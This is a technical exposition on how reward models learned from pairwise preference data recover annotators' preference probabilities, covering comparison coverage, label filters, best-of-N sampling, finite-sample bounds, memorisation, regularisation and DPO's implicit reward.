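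If there is one prompt, every response has its own reward and the test distribution is uniform, λ has a simple interpretation. Draw each response as a point, and join each compared pair by a line whose weight is its share of the comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that λ is the number of responses times the graph's Fiedler value, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the Laplacian. The Fiedler value is zero exactly when the graph falls into separate parts. Their proof also shows that the mean squared error of the reward gaps on random pairs of test responses is at most 2/λ times the error on compared pairs. For four responses, this gives:

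| Comparisons | λ | Largest possible ratio of test error to error on compared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All six pairs equally often | 2.67 | 0.75 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D equally often | 0.78 | 2.6 |
| A–B and C–D 49.5% each, B–C 1% | 0.04 | 51 |
| A–B and C–D 50% each | 0 | no limit |

The first ratio is below 1 because two random draws sometimes give the same response, and the error is then zero. In the realisable case with unlimited data, the error on compared pairs falls to zero, so any positive λ is enough. The size of λ matters when some error remains.

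For rewards that are linear in a set of features, λ depends on the combination of features that varies least within compared pairs, relative to its variation among test responses. Let Σ_P be the average of dd^T over compared pairs, where d is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Let Σ_Q be the covariance of the features among test responses to the same prompt. Then λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2). In the example with sources and lengths, each feature varies within one of the compared pairs, so λ is positive. Adding tone as a feature makes λ zero, because tone never varies within a compared pair.

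Enlarging a model class can't raise λ, because the minimum then runs over more functions. A larger network may therefore be better able to represent the annotators' preferences, but the same comparisons may constrain its predictions less.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested the measure on real data. For each of four preference datasets, they trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs by fitting a linear layer on the frozen features of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which they had relabelled with an existing reward model. Here they compared training pairs directly with test pairs, so λ would be 1 if both had the same distribution.

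| Training data | Size of learned reward gaps | λ (in ten-thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general instructions. This mismatch would explain why the first two have a low λ and low accuracy despite their large reward gaps. But λ alone doesn't explain the accuracy ranking. SHP has the highest λ, yet training on UltraFeedback gave an accuracy almost 4 points higher. HH-RLHF also has almost four times the λ of PKU-SafeRLHF but is no more accurate. The researchers attribute UltraFeedback's advantage over SHP to its larger reward gaps, because an error of a given size is less likely to reverse the order of two responses whose rewards are far apart.

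Part of the reason is that λ describes the worst case. UltraFeedback's λ of about 0.0009 would allow errors on the test pairs to be 1,100 times as large as on the training pairs, but the model still got 82% of the test pairs right. In the team's simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when λ was low but not always good when it was high. The four datasets also have different annotators. If some annotators disagree with the reward model that labelled the test pairs, accuracy would suffer even with perfect coverage. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

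### Filters that depend on the label

Developers can select comparisons by prompt and by pair without changing any preference probability. If A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and developers discard half of those comparisons at random, they lose about half of A's wins and half of its losses, so A still wins about 70% of the rest.

A filter that depends on the label does change the probability. Suppose A wins 70 of every 100 comparisons, and the filter keeps all of A's wins but only half of its losses. That leaves 70 wins and 15 losses, so as the data grow, the fitted probability converges to 70/85, or 0.824, instead of 0.7. In general, a filter that keeps a fraction a of the wins and b of the losses multiplies the odds by a/b and adds log(a/b) to the reward gap. In this example, it adds log 2, or about 0.69.

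Such filters can look like ordinary data cleaning. A developer might discard labels that contradict an existing reward model, assuming they are mistakes. If that model scores A higher, this would remove all of A's losses. Discarding annotators' low-confidence labels has a similar but weaker effect if people who choose the less popular response tend to be less sure.

This problem can occur even when the model fits the data well. Suppose a filter keeps every comparison that a formal response won, but only half of those that an informal response won. The filtered data still follow the Bradley-Terry model if the original data did, but the learned reward adds a bonus of 0.69 for formality to the true reward. If developers know how often the filter keeps each kind of label, they can correct for it by weighting each label by the inverse of that frequency, unless the filter removes every label of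 some kind. In the first example, counting the 15 remaining losses twice restores the probability of 0.7.

### Best-of-N data

For many preference datasets, a language model writes N > 2 responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best one. The dataset pairs that response with either the worst or a random one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what reward models learn from such data if the judge never makes a mistake.

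They first consider a simplified procedure in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the language model. The winner and loser are then independent, so the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. The learned reward of a response is the logarithm of its probability of being the best of N, divided by its probability under the language model. This reward ranks responses in the judge's order, but the gaps depend on N. Suppose the language model writes A, B, C and D equally often, and the judge ranks them in that order. A is the best of N unless every draw misses it, so its probability of winning is 1 − (3/4)^N. Similar calculations for the others give these fitted probabilities:

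| N | A over B | B over C | C over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

The judge would always choose A over B, but with N = 2, B beats A 42% of the time in the dataset. This happens when B is the best of the N draws and the fresh draw turns out to be A, although the judge never compared them. The fitted probabilities therefore depend on the sampling procedure and on what else the language model tends to write, as well as on the judge's opinions. The fitted gap between a good response and a bad one grows as the model writes more responses of intermediate quality, even if the judge's opinion of the two stays the same.

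In the procedures developers use, the judge did prefer the winner to the loser. With a perfect judge, each pair always has the same winner, so its preference probability is 0 or 1 and no finite reward gap matches it. If developers limit the size of the rewards, the fit approaches that of the simplified procedure as N grows. The fit then ranks the responses approximately correctly, but the sizes of the reward gaps still depend on N and the limit.

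Real annotators are inconsistent, so it matters how the procedure selects the losing response. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley-Terry strengths 7, 3 and 3, so annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.7, and suppose they pick the best of the three with probability proportional to strength. If the dataset pairs the best response with a random one of the other two, A beats B with probability 7/13 × 1/2 and loses to B with probability 3/13 × 1/2. A therefore wins 0.7 of its comparisons with B, which matches the annotators' preference.

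If annotators instead then choose between the remaining two, and the dataset pairs the best response with the worst, A's share rises to about 0.80. The dataset now pairs A with B only when C ranks between them. That happens half the time when A is best, but only 30% of the time when B is best, because C then has to beat A. Whether the pair is included therefore depends on which response won, and this exaggerates the annotators' preference.

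Increasing N also narrows coverage. With a large N, nearly every pair contains one of the top responses, and Pukdee and colleagues show that the connectivity degree can fall exponentially. In a simulation of the simplified procedure, N = 2 was at least as accurate as larger values with 8,192 or more training pairs. With 131,072 pairs, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

In the experiments with real prompts, small N caught up with large N but never overtook it. Using 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as using 2,048 pairs with N = 16, and required generating half as much text. A large N therefore makes the most sense when labels are the main expense.

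### Letting an algorithm choose the pairs

Because annotation is expensive, some algorithms choose the most informative pairs to label. Maximum likelihood can still recover the preference distribution if some reward function in the model class matches the annotators' preference probabilities and the chosen pairs are connected. The algorithm may use earlier labels to choose the next pair, since the new label is still a fresh draw with the right preference probability. The decision to include a pair must not depend on that pair's new label.

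*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose which responses to compare, assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Its theoretical method draws some pairs from the current language model in the usual way. For the rest, it draws one response from a version of the model that favours high rewards and the other from a version that favours low ones. Under the paper's assumptions, choosing pairs this way changes how quickly training approaches the true preferences, but not the preferences it approaches. In experiments with an existing reward model in place of annotators, a simplified version of the method needed over 40% less annotation and computing in one training setup.

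If no reward function fits people's preferences, choosing pairs actively changes the KL projection, just as comparing A and B more often moved A into first place in the earlier example. A similar problem can arise when a reward function does fit their preferences but an AI judge provides the labels. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that a judge's errors may cancel out under one comparison distribution but not under another.

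Suppose people prefer answers that cite a source with probability 0.7 on every topic. An AI judge prefers them with probability 0.8 on medical questions and 0.6 on cooking questions. If both topics are equally common, a reward model whose only feature is whether the answer cites a source will learn 0.7. If an algorithm selects four medical questions for every cooking question, the reward model will learn 0.76. Checking the judge against people on the original mix of questions wouldn't have revealed this error.

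Du and colleagues fit the judge's deviations and the human reward together, using some trusted human labels. They choose the pairs that tell them most about the human reward after accounting for those deviations. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, they used a proxy to measure how much worse a language model would do by following the learned rewards. This loss was 29.1% lower on average than when they ignored the judge's deviations in choosing pairs. Their theory shows that accounting for the deviations can do worse than ignoring them if the model of the deviations is inaccurate.

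### Responses from a later language model

Reinforcement learning also creates a coverage problem, because the annotators compared responses from an earlier language model and training then shifts the model towards responses with high rewards. Some of these responses have high rewards only because the reward model is wrong about them. Even if the reward model matches the annotators on every pair they compared, its errors on other kinds of responses can affect what the language model learns to produce.

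Eisenstein and colleagues tested how far the comparisons determine the learned reward model. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. For summaries and the largest model size, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time.

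Some of this disagreement may have been over summaries of nearly equal quality. However, reward models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen summaries significantly lower rewards than reward models from the same run did, and this difference didn't disappear in larger models. Reinforcement learning against one of the reward models reduced agreement further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

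Combining five reward models worked better than using one, particularly when they came from different pretraining runs, but it didn't help with errors that all five shared. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that high accuracy on familiar pairs doesn't guarantee good results once a reward model is in use.

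A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, which Feng and colleagues describe as standard practice. Annotators then judge the kinds of responses the language model currently writes. If they compare these responses only with one another, the old and new responses to a prompt form two separate groups, and only the network's shared features determine the gap between them. Comparing some new responses with old ones for the same prompt connects the two groups.

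## From infinite data to finite samples

The KL identity applies to the population loss, but developers can only minimise the training loss, which is an average over the labels they collected. The fitted preference probabilities approach the annotators' only if a reward function with a nearly minimal training loss also has a nearly minimal population loss. This depends on how many candidate reward functions there are relative to the number of labels.

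### Why the lowest training loss is misleading

The training loss of any fixed reward function approaches its population loss as the sample grows, but training searches a class of functions and keeps the one with the lowest training loss. In a large class, some functions will have a low training loss by chance.

Statisticians deal with this through uniform convergence, which means that the training loss is close to the population loss for every function in the class at once. Suppose the two losses differ by at most ε for all of them. Let r̂ be the function with the lowest training loss and r* the one with the lowest population loss, and write L̂ for the training loss. Then

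L(r̂) ≤ L̂(r̂) + ε ≤ L̂(r*) + ε ≤ L(r*) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because r̂ minimizes the training loss over the class. Its population loss is therefore within 2ε of the best in the class. If training stops above the minimum, the excess training loss adds to this bound.

The size of ε depends on how many reward functions the class contains. Suppose there are M of them and no reward gap exceeds 3, so that the loss on one label varies by at most 3 nats. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, shows that with n labels ε is at most 3√(log(40M)/(2n)) with probability 0.95. For 100,000 labels, this bound is 0.028 for a million functions and 0.038 for a trillion. The class can be very large because the bound depends only on the logarithm of M, but the bound approaches zero only if that logarithm grows more slowly than the number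 of labels.

Neural networks form infinite classes, so theorists replace log M with other measures of capacity. Pukdee and colleagues use Rademacher complexity. To compute it, we replace each label with a coin flip, find the reward function whose gaps correlate best with the flips, and average that correlation over many sets of flips. If the correlation stays high as the number of comparisons grows, the class can fit noise and the bound is useless.

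These arguments also assume that training gets close to the minimum. The logistic loss is convex in the reward gap, but the loss for richer kinds of feedback may not be. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* lets annotators prefer either option, call the two equivalent, or call them incomparable. It proves that with two or more objectives, no model that treats these four answers sensibly has a convex loss. The paper's bound on the error of the learned probabilities also contains a term that doesn't vanish as the amount of data grows.

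### Memorising labels

Most pairs in a preference dataset have a single label. Suppose annotators prefer one response to the other with probability 0.7 in every pair, and a network large enough to treat each pair separately gives the observed label a probability of 0.99. The training loss is −log 0.99, or 0.01, far below the entropy of 0.61. A fresh label for the same pair agrees with the old one with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the expected loss on fresh labels is

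−0.58 log 0.99 − 0.42 log 0.01 = 1.94.

The network can memorise the label of every pair, so it can reproduce any of the 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, and log M grows in proportion to n. Hoeffding's bound on ε therefore stays above 2.7 however many pairs are collected, while a model that always predicted 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.69.

Averaging the predictions can hide the problem. Over all pairs, the mean predicted probability for the more popular response is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, which is very close to the true value of 0.7. Yet every individual prediction is off by at least 0.29.

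Now suppose one response in each of 1,000 pairs cites a source, and the model has a single weight for citing. If annotators choose the response with the source 700 times, the model learns a weight of 0.85 and predicts that response will be chosen with probability 0.70, with a standard error of 0.014. The estimate is this precise even though each pair has only one label, because all 1,000 labels help estimate the same weight.

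However, a single weight may be too few. Suppose annotators prefer sources with probability 0.9 on medical questions and 0.5 on cooking questions, and the two topics are equally common. The model still learns 0.7, and its average KL divergence is 0.102 nats no matter how much data it gets. A separate weight for each topic removes this error. In classical statistics, estimating d weights from n labels adds about d/(2n) nats to the population loss when there are many labels per weight. With 1,000 labels, two weights add only 0.001 nats and ten add 0.005. But if the developers keep subdividing until each pair has its own weight, the model memorises the labels again.

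The model class must therefore be rich enough to contain the annotators' preferences, but restricted enough that many labels help determine each quantity being estimated. In theory, one can meet both demands by enlarging the class as the dataset grows, but at a slower rate.

Uniform convergence is sufficient for this but not necessary. Large networks often learn general patterns even when they have the capacity to memorise, because the training procedure favours some solutions over others. When preferences are noisy, though, a near-zero training loss always means that the predicted probabilities for the training pairs are inaccurate. A network that matched the annotators' preference probabilities exactly would have a training loss close to the entropy of their choices. If its loss is far lower, its predictions for those pairs follow the individual labels instead of the underlying preference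 frequencies.

### When no finite rewards fit best

Maximum likelihood can fail even with two responses and several labels. If A beats B in all ten comparisons, the likelihood is σ(a)¹⁰, where a is the reward gap. The likelihood rises towards 1 as the gap widens but never reaches it, so no finite gap maximizes it. When the true probability of preferring A is 0.95, all ten labels will favor A by chance 60% of the time.

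In 1957, Lester Ford found the exact condition for a finite maximum. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) states it in terms of sports teams. Finite estimates exist if and only if the teams can't be divided into two groups so that one group won every game between them. The condition fails if any team never loses or never wins.

Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, state the condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. A finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists, and is unique up to a constant, exactly when following the arrows leads from every item to every other.

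If the condition fails, the data still determine some of the probabilities. Butler and Whelan sort pairs by where the arrows lead:

- If they lead from A to B and back, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If they lead from A to B but not back, the model predicts that A always wins.
- If they lead in neither direction, any probability fits equally well.

Suppose A and B each beat C every time, and nobody compares A with B. The comparisons connect all three responses, but they don't determine the probability of preferring A to B, because maximum likelihood puts both rewards infinitely far above C's and leaves the gap between them arbitrary. Connected comparisons therefore determine the preference probabilities only if the labels are also mixed enough.

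Reward-model data usually violate Ford's condition for every prompt, because with two responses and one label, one response never loses. If each response had its own reward parameter, maximum likelihood would push the reward gap in every pair toward infinity.

Shared features can prevent this, but only if there are enough labels. A linear reward has no finite maximum-likelihood fit if some weighting of the features ranks every training pair the way its label does. A classical result on linear separation is that d features can almost always fit fewer than about 2d random labels perfectly. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters represents a text as 4,096 numbers, so a linear layer on top could fit about 8,000 random labels, and more if the labels followed a pattern.

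This may have affected the test on real datasets, in which Pukdee and colleagues trained such layers on 10,000 pairs. They report typical reward gaps between 8.8 and 11.3, which correspond to preference probabilities above 0.9998, closer to unanimity than human annotators usually come. Gaps this large suggest that the layers could fit nearly all the training labels, though only the training loss could confirm it.

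If annotators are unanimous in the population, and not merely in the sample, more data won't produce a finite maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward gap. During training, the predicted probability still converges to the correct value of 1, but the gap grows without limit, so its size depends on when training stops. If gradient descent starts from a gap of zero and takes very small steps, the gap a for a unanimous pair after training time t satisfies a + exp(a) = t + 1, and eventually grows like the logarithm of t. Reaching a predicted probability of 0.999 takes about ten times as long as reaching 0.99. Two developers who train on the same data but stop at different times can therefore get different gaps, and reinforcement learning will respond to the difference.

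The direction of the weights is more stable than their size, so the ranking can settle while the rewards keep growing. *Mind the Gap* notes that gradient descent on this kind of loss drives the parameters towards the solution that separates the pairs by the widest margin.

### Many responses and few comparisons

We can check Ford's condition only after collecting the labels. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, show how to predict whether it will hold. They take the comparison graph used to compute the connectivity degree and multiply the weight of each line by p(1 − p), where p is the preference probability. This factor measures how much information one label gives about the reward gap. It is 0.25 when annotators split evenly and about 0.01 when they agree 99% of the time.

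With K responses and n comparisons, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√K if the second-smallest eigenvalue of the new graph's Laplacian is at least 2 log K / n.

For example, suppose annotators compare each pair of 100 responses once, which takes 4,950 comparisons. If no preference probability exceeds about 0.90, the eigenvalue is large enough, and a finite maximum exists with probability at least 0.8. This lower bound rises with the number of responses, reaching 0.98 for 10,000 responses if the eigenvalue condition holds.

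Bong and Rinaldo also apply their theorem to sparse random comparisons, where each pair has the same small chance of being selected. The likelihood has a finite maximum with probability approaching 1 if the average number of opponents per response grows faster than the product of log K and the largest odds of one response beating another. This guarantee therefore requires more opponents when preferences are more lopsided.

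Chatbot Arena easily meets such requirements. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, it had 1.7 million comparisons between 130 chatbots, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. A typical reward-model dataset has N responses and only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared with only one other. With 10,000 responses, log K alone is 9.2. The theory of separate scores therefore provides no guarantee for such data, and a reward model has to rely on features that responses share.

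Much of the earlier theory assumes that all scores lie within a known limit, which ensures that the likelihood has a maximum at finite scores. Bong and Rinaldo object that researchers seldom know this limit in advance, and they prove an error bound without it. Their bound depends on the score gaps between responses that annotators actually compared, so a huge gap between the best and worst responses raises the bound less if nobody compares them directly.

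### How quickly the estimates improve

The simplest case with shared features is a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao studied in 2023. With n labels, the population loss exceeds its minimum by roughly d/(2n) nats. For 4,096 features and 100,000 labels, the excess is about 0.020 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the root-mean-square error of the predicted probabilities is at most about 0.10. A million labels would reduce this bound to about 0.03. The approximation assumes that the true reward is linear in these features, that the rewards and features are bounded, and that the labels are independent. Every weighted combination of the features must also differ between the two items in at least some of the compared pairs.

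For deep networks, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* assumes that the true reward is an unknown smooth function of an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its bound on the truncated KL divergence is proportional to the network's depth and shrinks like

n^(−s/(s + d)),

where s increases with the smoothness of the true preferences. The theorem also requires training to come close to the lowest loss in a suitably restricted family of networks.

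The embedding's dimension strongly affects how many more labels it takes to halve the bound. The table shows how many times more labels this takes when s is 2, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Dimension of the embedding | Exponent | Increase in labels needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 100 | 0.02 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ times |
| 4,096 | 0.0005 | about 10⁶¹⁷ times |

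The theorem proves that the predictions eventually converge, but it can't explain why reward models work with 100,000 labels at the dimensions of real language models. Reward models presumably benefit from structure that the theorem doesn't assume. For instance, preferences might depend on only a few directions in the embedding.

The paper's bound on the error in a reward gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so the bound is large when preferences are nearly unanimous. The researchers therefore recommend comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close. This helps in estimating the gaps but makes it harder to rank the responses correctly.

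Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound for any class of bounded reward functions that contains the true reward. The mean squared error of the reward gaps on test pairs is at most a constant times the Rademacher complexity plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, all divided by the connectivity degree, where n is the number of labels. If the complexity also shrinks like 1/√n, the bound on the root-mean-square error shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

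Their simulation roughly follows this pattern in the middle of its range. With annotators who obeyed the Bradley-Terry model, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.054 with 2,048 triples to 0.029 with 32,768, 16 times as many. But the error barely changed between 128 and 512 triples or between 32,768 and 131,072. The standard errors for the two largest datasets are 0.003 to 0.004, so the experiment is too noisy to establish a rate.

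### Penalties and early stopping

Developers can keep a reward model from memorising in several ways, each of which affects the estimated probabilities differently. They often penalise large rewards or large weights. If the penalty for one pair is 0.05 times the squared reward gap, its effect depends on whether developers add it to the total loss over all labels or to the average loss.

| Labels in favour of A | No penalty | Penalty added to total loss | Penalty added to average loss |
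|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Either penalty makes the gap finite when A has won its only comparison. If developers add the penalty to the total loss, its effect fades as they collect more labels. If they add it to the average loss with a fixed weight, the estimate stays at 0.64 even with infinite data, so they must shrink the weight as the dataset grows to recover the preference probabilities.

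Early stopping works because a network learns shared patterns faster than individual labels. In the example of 1,000 pairs in which one response cites a source, suppose the model has a shared weight for citing and a separate weight for each pair. Every prediction starts at 0.5, so each pair pushes both its own weight and the shared weight by 0.5. The 700 wins push the shared weight up and the 300 losses push it down, for a net push of 200, so it moves 400 times as fast as each separate weight at first. It gets close to 0.85 before the separate weights have moved noticeably, and a model stopped at that point predicts about 0.70 for every pair. If training continues, the separate weights memorise the labels.

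If the model has no shared weight, stopping early limits overfitting but doesn't recover the preferences. At best, the model gives each observed winner a probability of 0.58, the chance that a fresh label agrees. Its loss on fresh labels is then 0.680, much lower than 1.94 but still well above the entropy of 0.611.

Developers usually decide when to stop training by checking the loss on held-out labels. Since the entropy of the annotators' labels is the same for every model, the difference between two models' held-out losses estimates the difference between their KL divergences from the annotators' distribution. Pukdee and colleagues chose the learning rate for their simulations this way, using 2,048 held-out triples.

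### Softer labels and repeated labels

Label smoothing replaces each label with a less certain one. Instead of treating the chosen response as the winner with probability 1, the loss might treat it as the winner with probability 0.9. For one pair, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is then

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

where p is the preference probability. A preference of 0.7 becomes 0.66, and a unanimous one becomes 0.9. This keeps the reward gaps finite and makes memorising less harmful. A network that memorised the smoothed labels would have a loss of 1.03 on fresh labels instead of 1.94. But like a fixed penalty on the average loss, smoothing introduces an error that more data don't remove.

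Smoothing can also make preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model stop fitting it. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.8 each, and A to C with probability 0.941, as the model requires. After smoothing, the three probabilities are 0.74, 0.74 and 0.853. The first two imply log-odds of 2.09 for A over C, but the third gives 1.76, so no scalar reward matches all three.

Annotators who press the wrong button 10% of the time have the same effect on the data. If developers know this error rate, they can model the probability that y is recorded as preferred as 0.1 + 0.8σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). The rewards then recover the intended preferences. Smoothing the targets without changing the prediction adds more noise instead of correcting for it.

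Collecting repeated labels for each pair reduces the noise in its observed preference frequency. For a preference probability of 0.7, the standard error of this frequency is 0.46 with one label, 0.14 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. A network that memorised the frequencies from a hundred labels per pair would lose only about 0.005 nats.

With a fixed budget, labeling the same pair repeatedly leaves fewer distinct pairs. If the model shares a weight across many pairs, a thousand labels on different pairs are as informative about that weight as a thousand on one pair, and they can be more informative because they also average out each pair's peculiarities. Repeated labels are most valuable for checking a reward model, or for pairs whose own probability matters.

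Labeling each pair several times helps only if developers keep all the labels. If they keep only the majority's choice, a preference of 0.7 becomes 0.78 with three labels per pair and 0.84 with five, and the model will converge to these exaggerated probabilities.

### Does a low loss guarantee the right ranking?

Many uses of a reward model require only the order of the responses. The near-synonym example from *Mind the Gap* casts doubt on whether the order is easier to get right than the probabilities. The paper uses this example to prove that no single formula can turn a small excess loss (the loss above the lowest that the class can achieve) into a useful bound on the ranking error for every distribution of comparisons.

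In that example, the two rewards can differ by at most 0.01, so ranking the pair wrongly adds only 0.005 nats of excess loss. Requiring an excess loss below 0.001 nats doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either, because the same proof works for a closer pair, whose rewards can differ by at most 0.002. For any positive tolerance, some pair is close enough to be ranked wrongly without exceeding it.

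A developer, however, has one fixed distribution. If it consists of the first pair alone, any excess loss below 0.005 guarantees the correct ranking, and training that approaches the minimum loss will eventually fall below that threshold. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds at the same rate for all distributions, but it doesn't show that a model can approach the minimum on one distribution and keep ranking this pair wrongly.

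When the preferences are realisable, a fixed distribution allows a more general guarantee. If annotators prefer one option in a pair at least 70% of the time and the model ranks the other higher, the excess loss on that pair is at least 0.0823 nats. An average excess loss of 0.005 nats therefore means that at most about 6% of comparisons can involve such pairs. As the average excess loss goes to zero, so does the share of misranked comparisons, excluding exact ties, at a rate that depends on how many pairs are close to even.

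If the preferences aren't realisable, the ranking can be wrong even at the exact minimum, as in the earlier example where the fit ranks B above A although 60% of annotators prefer A.

The theorem's main assumption is also less natural than the paper suggests. It requires that for any tolerance there are two responses that no function in the class separates by more than that amount. But if the final layer's weights can be scaled without limit, a model that separates two responses at all can be made to separate them by any amount. The paper relies on such scaling in a later theorem, under which driving the loss to zero on a finite set of pairs with consistent, unanimous labels ranks every pair correctly. The negative result therefore applies best to models with limited weights.

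As a remedy, *Mind the Gap* proposes requiring every function in the class to separate any two responses by a margin of at least γ. The excess ranking error is then at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ. This is a strong guarantee, but the margin prevents the model from recovering moderate preferences. With a margin of 1, the model can't predict any probability between 0.27 and 0.73.

The paper's practical version subtracts the margin from the reward gap inside the loss, which penalises correct rankings whose gap is too small. This too distorts the probabilities. With a margin of 1 and a preference probability of 0.7, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.43, compared with 0.85 without the margin, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.7.

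A refinement makes the margin smaller for similar responses. In a test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, the model trained this way had a gap of about 6.3 between the two responses (a preference probability of 0.998), compared with 1.7 (0.85) for the ordinary loss. The paper reports this as a success because the loss fell close to zero. But if annotators can hardly tell the responses apart, the correct probability is close to 0.5, and the refined method is further from it than the ordinary loss.

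Pukdee and colleagues derive a more useful guarantee by considering how far apart the true rewards are. A model ranks a pair correctly if its error in the reward gap is smaller than the gap itself. Among pairs with a true gap of at least k, it can therefore go wrong only where its error is k or more. Such errors occur on at most a fraction of all pairs equal to the mean squared error divided by k². So, for any k,

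accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a gap of at least k) − (mean squared error)/k².

Their theorem uses the earlier bound on the mean squared error and the k that gives the highest guaranteed accuracy. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.2, 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, and 60% have a gap of at least 1. Setting k to 0.5 guarantees an accuracy of at least 90% − 16% = 74%, while setting k to 1 guarantees only 56%.

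This guarantee is compatible with the theorem in *Mind the Gap*. If all the test pairs had a true gap of 0.01, the bound would guarantee nothing until the root-mean-square error fell below 0.01. In an ordinary mix, pairs with tiny gaps can lower the guaranteed accuracy by at most their share of the total. The bound requires the class to contain the true reward, an assumption the near-synonym proof does not need.

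To test the effect of reward gaps, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the rewards of their 16 simulated responses with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that no two were closer than 0.125. With few training triples, the model ranked the evenly spaced responses considerably more accurately. The advantage shrank as the data grew and was largest on the pairs that had originally been closest. Developers can't space out their annotators' preferences like this, but mistakes on close pairs matter least to annotators. If 51% of annotators prefer A, a model that picks B still gives 49% the response they wanted.

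## When the reward is defined by a policy

Many developers use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023) to fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. DPO minimises the same loss used to train a reward model, but computes the reward from the probabilities that the language model gives to the two responses. The link between the loss and the KL divergence therefore still holds, but training can reach only the rewards that some version of the language model defines.

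### The implicit reward

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. Write π for the policy in training and π_ref for the reference policy, usually the language model before preference training. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a reward r is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

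r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gaps. Rafailov and colleagues therefore use the first term alone as the reward. This implicit reward is positive for responses that have become more probable since training began and negative for those that have become less probable. The DPO loss for one comparison is

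−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities, and annotators prefer A with probability 0.7. The loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 0.85 higher than B's. With β = 1, the trained policy is then 2.3 times as likely to write A as B. With β = 0.1, it is about 4,800 times as likely. Both policies encode a preference probability of 0.7, but we need β and the reference policy to recover that probability from either one.

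Rafailov and colleagues state that DPO inherits consistency from the Bradley-Terry model, under suitable assumptions about the preference data. They cite Bong and Rinaldo, whose theorems apply to models where every response has its own score. They also prove that the implicit reward loses no generality, because subtracting β log Z(x) turns any reward function into an implicit reward. This term is constant for each prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change the preference probabilities.

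*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser, even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example, annotators prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.6 each, and B to C with probability 0.9. With a uniform reference policy, equal numbers of comparisons and β = 1, both methods favour B, giving A, B and C the probabilities 0.40, 0.46 and 0.14.

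### What the policy class must contain

The proof that the implicit reward loses no generality shows that a suitable policy exists for every reward function, but not that a given network can represent it. DPO can recover the preference distribution only if the network can represent the optimal policy for the true reward R. Otherwise, the preferences aren't realisable, even if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

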